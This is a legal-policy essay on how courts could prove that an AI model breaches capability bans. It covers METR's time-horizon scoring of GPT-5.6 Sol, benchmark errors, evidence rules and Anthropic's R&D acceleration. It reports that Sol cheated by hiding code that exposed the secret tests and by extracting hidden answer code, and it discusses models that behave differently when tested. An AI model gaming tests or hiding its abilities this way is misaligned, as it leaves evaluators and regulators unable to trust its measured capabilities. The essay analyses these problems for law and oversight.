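METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers knew what the model had done but not how to score it.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

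Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In its 26 June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the people who write a legal test could unintentionally change the result.

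METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring the attempts in which Sol stole the answer has a drawback. Scoring them as failures may understate Sol's ability, because the testers did not find out whether it could have solved the tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes treats finding the answer key as the same skill as writing the program. Discarding them avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a powerful model.

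Whether a test should score cheating as failure, as METR usually does, depends on what the statute forbids. If the statute restricts the ability to do long programming jobs, METR's rule is reasonable because it gives no credit for work the model did not do. But if it covers circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, as the American bill does, some of the cheating is evidence of the forbidden trait. A prosecutor could then use an attempt that METR scored as a failure to show that the model found and exploited a weakness.

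### Would 11.3 hours prove a breach of an 8-hour limit?

Suppose a statute bans models with a time horizon above 8 hours and requires courts to count cheating as failure. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours is above the limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes values below the limit.

To turn the interval into a probability, assume that the true horizon is equally likely to be above or below 11.3 hours. Assume also that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 hours to 10 is the same distance as going from 10 to 20. In a bell curve, the lower end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations below the middle. The standard deviation on the lower side is therefore:

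ln(11.3 / 5) / 1.96 ≈ 0.42

The distance from the estimate down to the limit, in standard deviations, is:

ln(11.3 / 8) / 0.42 ≈ 0.83

About 80% of a bell curve lies above that point, so there is roughly an 80% chance that the model exceeds the limit. Other reasonable ways of fitting a curve to METR's figures give between 74% and 86%. A civil court could therefore find it more likely than not that the company broke the law. A criminal court should not convict on this evidence alone, because there is about a one-in-five chance that the model was legal. With the same data, the chance of a violation would reach 95% only if the limit were about 5.7 hours or lower.

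The table repeats the calculation for the other two ways of scoring.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 80% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | over 99% |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | cannot be calculated |

If a prosecutor persuaded the judge to discard the attempts in which the model cheated, a doubtful case would look overwhelming without any new evidence about the model. The statute therefore has to specify the scoring rule, and it should do so before anyone knows which side will benefit.

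These percentages also depend on assumptions that a defence expert would attack. A confidence interval describes how reliable a method is over many uses. A court could read it as the probability that one model exceeds a limit only if it had no other evidence about that model. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that METR missed some cheating, or that its coding tasks don't represent the abilities that worried legislators. METR itself relied on other evidence, including further test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, when it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

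Wide intervals are normal for this kind of test. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The whole interval is below 8 hours, so no prosecutor would rely on that test to show a breach. A limit on time horizons would be easiest to enforce against models far above it, but the longest estimates are the least reliable because METR has few tasks that long. Testers would need many more long tasks, and people would have to spend days on each one to time it.

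### Mistakes in the test itself

Even a carefully prepared test can contain many errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version, which Epoch released in June 2026 and which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original version and would not have crossed a legal threshold of 60%. The actual effect was probably much smaller, since not every error changes the score, but a defendant or a prosecutor could reasonably demand a new trial after a correction of that size.

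SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. OpenAI paid software engineers to check its 500 problems in 2024, but later found serious flaws in it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rest probably contains fewer such faults, because OpenAI chose to audit the problems where it expected trouble.

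OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors may not cancel out. Independent auditors should therefore check an official legal test before it takes effect, and the regulator should publish corrections. A court would also need to know which version of the test applied when the company built its model.

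### What the Volkswagen case adds

Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even a test without errors may understate what a model does in ordinary use. In a similar case involving cars, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of installing software in nearly half a million diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

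American regulations already called such software a "defeat device", meaning a part or program that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Exceptions include cases where the official test already substantially covers those conditions, or where the engine needs the change to avoid damage or an accident. The definition depends on what the device does, so the EPA could identify one without proving what any engineer intended. Manufacturers applying for approval also had to declare software that adjusts emission controls, and Volkswagen had not declared its software.

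The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, yet both passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which suggested that the equipment was working and that a diesel car could comply.

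The road tests did not prove that Volkswagen's cars had a defeat device. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and offered a recall, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the device after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The regulators' power to withhold approval seems to have mattered at least as much as the measurements.

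An AI statute could borrow the definition by banning any feature that makes a model perform worse in an official test than in ordinary use. This would cover a model that refuses to hack only when it recognises the official test, but not one that also refuses when customers ask. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company planning it. A court order to correct the model would make sense in either case, but a prison sentence would make sense only if someone had acted deliberately.

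Regulators would also need an equivalent of the road test. They could disguise official tasks as ordinary customer requests, or compare official scores with company records of how well the model does similar work for the developer's staff. If a model failed every official hacking test but found weaknesses in its developer's own networks each week, that difference would be a reason to examine the software and training records, as with Volkswagen. Those might supply the proof.

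### How American judges screen test results

A US federal judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough before a jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), requires the party offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the official who drafts these rules for the judiciary, dates the current wording to 1 December 2023. The judiciary added the more-likely-than-not standard to the text because many courts had been leaving reliability for juries to weigh.

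The main case is the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two families sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, claiming it had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts excluded the families' eight experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance is not essential and gave judges a more flexible list of factors to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely scientists accept it.

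Today's capability evaluations would do reasonably well on the first of these, because another team can repeat a test if it has the same model, tasks and harness. They would do worse on error rates. METR publishes confidence intervals, but these do not show how often its method would wrongly classify a legal model as illegal. Measuring that rate requires a group of models whose true abilities are already known. Testers could start by training models to have a particular ability, hiding it, and counting how often other testers find it.

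The Court also requires "fit", a valid connection between the evidence and the fact in dispute. In its example, an astronomer who testifies about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether a full moon made somebody behave irrationally. ARC-AGI-3 results would often fail this requirement. Astra's score of 99.9% is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but weak evidence that it can overthrow a government or outperform people in most domains. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Programming tests are similarly weak evidence that a model "greatly accelerates" AI research, which needs other measurements.

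A judge would probably admit a recording of a model breaking into a practice network more readily than an estimate of its time horizon. The jury can see most of what matters in the recording, and an expert only has to explain why the network was realistic. To accept a time horizon, the jury has to trust the selection of tasks, the human timings, the treatment of cheating and the curve fitted to the results. A judge might exclude the 11.3-hour figure, since the organisation that produced it does not think it is robust. Drafters who want prosecutors to win cases should therefore define thresholds by specific things a model does, where they can.

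The testers' independence would matter too. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review its report before publication. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A prosecutor could still use the report, particularly if its findings were unfavorable to OpenAI. If the findings were favorable, the jury should hear that OpenAI had the right to review the report and block some conclusions.

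In a criminal trial, the people who ran the test may have to testify in person. The Supreme Court decided in Smith v. Arizona (2024) that prosecutors could not have one forensic expert tell the jury what an absent analyst had found in a drug test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such findings without repeating them. A government laboratory that tested a model for a prosecution should therefore expect its staff to face cross-examination and keep good notes.

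### What happened to the proposed rule on AI evidence

The same committee has been working on a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert, and it published a draft in August 2025. The draft would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. Many commenters thought the term covered too much. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association worried about the rule's effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.

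In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and a low error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

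The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Drafters of an AI ban should assume that Rule 707 will not exist when the first cases reach court.

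Most capability evaluations would fall outside the rule because they don't rely on a model's opinion. When testers show that a model broke into a network, they are examining the model, much as a laboratory examines a gun by firing it. The rule would matter if the testers used a second AI model to mark the answers or detect cheating, and then presented its findings without an expert.

Without the rule, the law may not stop ordinary witnesses from repeating an AI system's conclusions in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. By the same reasoning, an engineer might tell a jury that a chatbot had rated the company's new model as superintelligent. A sensible judge would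 probably find a reason to exclude this testimony, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring an expert in cases under the AI statute.

### One official test, or any credible evidence?

Legislators can avoid many of these disputes by making the official test part of the offence. Drink-driving laws often do this by setting a limit for alcohol in the blood. An AI statute could similarly ban any model that breaks into more than 25 of the regulator's 50 test networks under published conditions. Companies would then know what to measure, and experts would disagree about much less.

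But a statute that accepts only the official test as proof can make other good evidence useless. *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, a law review article from the late 1990s, describes how this happened with American air pollution regulations, which set a reference test for each kind of factory. In United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp., a federal court in California held that the EPA could prove a violation of one air regulation only with that regulation's reference test. This severely limited enforcement, because a factory could run badly for months and then operate carefully on the day of a test.

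EPA's *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997) announced a change in regulations that let the agency use any "credible" data to prove that a factory had exceeded a limit, including continuous monitoring, engineering analyses and witness testimony. The reference tests remained important and the limit kept its precise meaning, because the regulations admit other evidence if it is relevant to whether the factory would have passed the proper test.

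Businesses objected that the rule made the limits stricter. A factory that passed an occasional test might briefly exceed the limit on other days, and continuous monitors would now record those lapses. A group of businesses challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1998 because the EPA had not yet applied the rule to anyone in the way they feared. Their objection has some merit for AI. If engineers set a pass mark based on models' performance in a two-day test, a prosecutor who uses six months of company records to find one exceptional success is effectively applying a lower limit.

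The EPA's approach still seems better for AI than relying on a single test. Suppose a model gets into 20 of the 50 official networks, five fewer than the limit allows, but the company's logs show that the model broke into 70% of similar networks for the company's security team. Under a statute like the one in *Kaiser Steel*, the company would win. Under a credible-evidence rule, the prosecutor could use the logs to argue that the model would have exceeded 25 if the testers had used the harness that the regulation requires. The company could answer that its own networks were easier, but both sides would be arguing about something measurable, which is how many official networks the model can get into with the required harness.

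EPA's *Technical Amendments to Credible Evidence Revisions* (1998) explains that the rule also removed any ambiguity about using other test data when a company certifies its own compliance. An AI statute with the same provision could stop a developer from certifying a model as legal based on one low official score when its own engineers had recorded higher ones.

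## Could a court find that an AI system "greatly accelerates" AI research?

The first trait on the American bill's list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" the process of AI research and development. Testers cannot show a jury a recording of this as they could of a model breaking into a practice network, and most of the evidence for it is in companies' records of how fast their own work is going. Suppose the bill, S. 5493, were already law, and a prosecutor used only public evidence to charge Anthropic over one of its current models.

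The prosecutor could try to prove either that the model automates research or that it greatly accelerates it. For acceleration, the bill doesn't specify which tasks belong to "the process", how much faster counts as "greatly", or what to compare the speed with. The prosecutor also has to show that the model, rather than extra staff or chips, caused the speed-up. The choice of tasks alone can change the answer. If engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and a model makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 64% as long as before, so research as a whole is only about 1.6 times as fast.

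### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

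METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking its other evidence into account, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

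Whether that is enough depends on how large a speed-up the judge thinks "greatly" requires. The method used earlier for time horizons gives a 33% to 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, and about a 97% chance that it is above 1.5. So on this measurement alone, a civil court could find a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but not a doubling.

Anthropic's own safety policy would help a prosecutor who had to argue for a number, because it sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic could hardly deny that a doubling is a great acceleration when its policy calls it dramatic. But a court would require stronger proof that AI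 was the cause than "plausibly" implies. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's lawyers could challenge the estimate on several grounds. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR concedes both points, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case the 1.9 estimate is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'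 are.

The jury would also have trouble checking METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A court might order Anthropic to produce that evidence, but even the METR and Anthropic researchers who have seen it are unsure how to interpret much of it.

The prosecutor would also need to tie the speed-up to a particular system, because the bill bans systems and METR measured a company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Model 4 could not have caused a speed-up that began a year earlier. Its high scores mostly reflect research that people did with older models, so they are better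 evidence against those models than against Model 4. The prosecutor would have to charge the company over an older model, or find records of what staff achieved with Model 4 after they received it.

### Faster than before, or faster than without AI?

METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, but a court deciding whether a model caused the acceleration needs to know how fast the company would be moving now without the model. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stresses that this figure is substantially uncertain.

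If progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed without AI would be 1.2, with the extra 0.2 coming from other improvements. AI therefore makes Anthropic 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the law required a doubling compared with no AI, METR's central figures would fall short, even though progress would be twice as fast as before. At METR's high figure of 3, the same calculation gives 2.1, which would meet the requirement.

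The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, which is unlikely. If AI had supplied a tenth of the earlier speed, progress without it would now run at 1.1, and the ratio would be 1.8.

"Without the model" could also mean that staff went back to the previous model. Under that reading, a company that released eight models in a row, each making research 10% faster than the last, could truthfully say that no single model had greatly accelerated research, even though its research speed had more than doubled. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date would prevent this.

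The evidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration is stronger than the evidence that AI did. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the sharp improvement in one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, might have come from unusually heavy training compute or from tuning to the company's own benchmarks. It found no reliable compute figures. METR, which had access to internal figures, is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, so a judge with only the public version might not let an expert present the 80% figure.

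An admission from the company could fill part of that gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." This is good evidence that AI is a cause, but it doesn't prove that AI "greatly" accelerates research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the full statement, in which McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

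### Why the published figures differ so much

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appears to contradict METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

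The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to measure. Part of the remaining gap may come from different baselines, since Benzinga describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with work done without AI. METR's main disagreement is with what Anthropic told the public, and it thinks "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A prosecutor would want the private version, because a jury may give more weight to what a company wrote without expecting it to be published.

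The estimates in Anthropic's technical reports on individual models conflict less than they seem to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives Claude Opus 5.5's estimate as "at least" 1.5 times, which does not rule out 2. The report on Haiku 5.5 gives 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Employees' own estimates are much larger. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

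Yet 12 and 2 could both be right, as a simple model from Cotra shows. In the model, half of a company's progress normally comes from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not increase, researchers' work has to speed up by three squared, or nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

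In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' speed, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two), and overall progress would be only 20% faster. A court would therefore have to decide whether "the process" means the researchers' work or the resulting improvement in models. The first reading would give the prosecutor a much larger number but weaker evidence.

Code output is another possible measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR dispute his assumptions.

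| Published figure | What it measures | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | Does not show the cause |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with all developers' models | Does not isolate Anthropic |
| About 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity | Quick, informal polls |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day | Counts quantity, not quality |

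### Has AI already "automated" research?

A prosecutor who relied on the word "automate" would not have to prove any particular speed. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges, so it has automated much of the coding part of research. If the bill means automating the whole research process, the evidence favours the company. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

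Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A prosecutor would probably present this as an admission. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so both sides would want people to rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. Even an accurate 26% would not settle whether Claude greatly accelerates the research, because Claude might lead many routine tasks while people still lead the few that determine whether a new model succeeds.

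OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in a post titled *Research acceleration*, saying it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The tech site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. A system that needs this much help automates research only in a loose sense. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, and that system would be much harder to defend under the bill.

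### How to estimate what would have happened without the model

The most direct method is a controlled trial. Developers list the tasks they need to do, and a random draw decides which ones they may do with AI. METR ran such a trial in 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it made them faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, not current models, but it is a good reason to distrust the Slack polls.

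Trials have become harder to run as people rely more on AI. In February, METR (2026) quoted a developer in a later trial who avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, in case they were randomly assigned to work without AI. If many people do this, the trial leaves out the tasks where AI helps most and underestimates its effect. A regulator could choose the tasks itself and pay people for the extra hours of working without AI.

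A company could measure how much a new model speeds up research by giving it to research teams at different times, in random order. Suppose two groups of teams each finish 10 experiments a month. The first group gets the model in March and soon finishes 18 a month. The second group, still waiting for the model, rises to 12 because the company has bought more chips. The model therefore increased the number of experiments finished by a factor of 1.5 (18 ÷ 12). Comparing the first group only with its own past would give 1.8, which includes the effect of the new chips.

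This comparison works only if the groups stay reasonably separate. If the waiting teams use software that the others wrote with the model, they also speed up, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the teams with the model run more experiments and take chips away from the others. Records of ordinary launches are even less reliable, because a company may give a new model first to the teams that expect to gain most from it. The new department could make a randomised launch a condition of a charter. Congress would also need to exempt such studies from the ban on possession.

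A survey could at least define the gain more clearly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time. An employee who claimed a twelvefold gain in a poll might give a much lower figure under cross-examination after hearing this definition.

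### Casar's narrower ban, and two ways to write it

According to Reason, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its assessment. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the subject of the "skinny bill" he proposed the same month. If the bill's definition covers only AI that works without human input, METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has not reached it. Reason describes RSI as AI that "iteratively designs and builds better AI", without that condition. Under this description, a court would again have to decide how much human help is allowed.

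Congress could define the trait by the result of a trial:

> A system greatly accelerates AI research if, in a trial supervised by the Department, researchers using it complete the Department's listed research tasks in less than half the median time of comparable researchers using only software released before 1 January 2025.

The prosecutor would then have to prove the trial's result and that the company had the system. Nobody would need to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it, and the fixed date would stop a company from comparing each model with the last. The wording would also cover a capable model that its owner had never used for research. But faster tasks do not always mean faster progress. On the simple model described earlier, the wording could outlaw a system that sped up overall progress by only 20%.

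Alternatively, Congress could forbid an activity:

> No person may allow an AI system to start a training run above 10²⁴ operations, or to change its design, unless a named employee has first reviewed and approved the decision.

Under this version, the prosecutor needs the company's logs to prove the size of the run, what the AI system decided, and whether anyone approved it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove how fast the research went, what baseline to compare it with, or what caused the speedup. But the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting people, so the company could probably comply and still keep nearly all of that acceleration. It could also get around the rule by telling an employee to approve everything. The law should therefore require reviewers to record their reasons, and a prosecutor could point out that someone who approved 400 changes in a day cannot have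 reviewed them properly.

The trial wording is better if Congress is mainly worried about speed, and the approval rule is better if it is worried about people losing control of the work. Congress could also use both. The trial's result could determine whether a company needs permission to use a model for research, and criminal penalties could apply only to unapproved training runs, which a jury could identify from the logs.

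## Which act and what state of mind must be proved?

Company logs can show when a training run started, how large it was and who approved it. Whether the run was a crime also depends on which act the statute forbids and what the people in charge knew or intended, so if two companies trained identical models on the same day, only one might be guilty.

### When each act is complete

A law on training can forbid starting a run, exceeding a number of operations, or producing a model with a certain ability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill about liability for disasters, counts anyone who has "initiated the training" of a very large model as a developer, and that wording would suit a ban on starting a run. Logs make it easy to date the start of a run and the moment it passes a compute limit, but a model may cross a capability threshold without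 anyone noticing. In the earlier example, the limit was 25 of a regulator's 50 practice networks. If the copy saved on day 40 gets into 18 networks and the copy from day 50 gets into 28, the model crossed the limit sometime between those days. The exact day would matter if the law took effect on day 45, or if the chief executive resigned then.

Possession continues for as long as someone controls the weights, so a prosecutor can allege possession on any date in that period. American courts hold that a person can possess something without physically holding it if they have the power and the intention to control it. A customer who can log in to a distant server and copy the weights would probably possess them, but a cloud company that stores the same weights encrypted, without the key, probably would not.

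Funding is harder to fit into a ban because investors pay before the system displays a forbidden trait. S. 5493 forbids funding a system that displays a precursor trait. An investor who pays in January for a model that first displays the trait in June was not funding such a system in January. A prosecutor would need to prove a payment made after the trait appeared, or Congress would have to forbid funding work that the investor knows is meant to produce a forbidden system.

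Acquisition of a model is complete when the model is delivered, for instance when a download finishes. Drafters can also make the offence apply earlier, to dealings in hardware. Model legislation from 2024, which Reason criticised, would have made it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form. Deployment is complete when somebody first puts the model to use. Since S. 5493 counts internal use as deployment, it should distinguish using a model for work from testing it.

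ControlAI's draft of the British bill largely avoids these questions of timing. It forbids "activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence, so the offence begins with the activity, whatever the result. Each further day counts as another offence, for which a court may add a fine of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover.

### Reaching earlier steps

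If the offence requires a finished system, prosecutors cannot bring the main charge until the system exists. By then someone may have copied the weights, or the system may be beyond anyone's control. Criminal law already allows prosecutors to act sooner, mainly by charging attempt or conspiracy.

The Model Penal Code, a template that American lawyers published in 1962 and many states have followed, defines an attempt as a "substantial step" towards a crime, taken with the purpose of committing it. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim and possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances. A company's purchase of 20,000 AI chips would be weak evidence of a criminal purpose because the chips have many lawful uses. The case would be much stronger if the company also had a design for a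 forbidden model, had reserved the chips for a training run of the size that model required, and had told engineers to disable the logs.

English law sets the threshold for an attempt later, at an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In R v Campbell (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from a post office door with an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in. By that standard, a company that had bought the chips and written the code might not be guilty of an attempt until it started the training run. Parliament can avoid this problem by making preparation itself an offence, as it did for terrorism in 2006. ControlAI's draft does much the same by prohibiting "activities designed to" develop superintelligence.

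Conspiracy can apply at an earlier stage. Under the general federal statute, two people commit it when they agree to commit a federal crime and one of them does anything to carry out the agreement, even something lawful such as booking a data centre. The evidence is usually messages and testimony from someone who was present at the discussions. This rule can be harsh in a company, where nearly everything starts with an agreement at a meeting, so the requirement that each conspirator intend the crime is important.

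Under both the Model Penal Code and English law, a person can generally be guilty of an attempt even if the plan could never have worked. A prosecutor who can prove that a company was trying to build a superintelligence would therefore not have to prove that its design would have succeeded, which probably no expert could do. There is no general federal law against attempts, so Congress would have to prohibit them in the AI statute itself. Attempt also usually requires purpose, so the offense would cover a laboratory that set out to build a forbidden system but not one that only risked building one.

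### A capability that needs a little more work

The summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" forbidden abilities. Whether or not that wording returns, any capability limit must address legal models that a few days of modification would make illegal. Gun laws have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

American law counts a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to fire automatically. In United States v. Smith (1973), a federal appeals court held that this covered a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. In Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms. Someone had built a working pistol from one of the kits in 21 minutes with common tools. The regulation tells officials to consider the time, skill, equipment, parts and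 money a conversion takes. Britain's Firearms Act 1982 sets a more specific test, under which an imitation gun is readily convertible if the work takes no special skill in making firearms and only tools people commonly use for building and maintenance at home.

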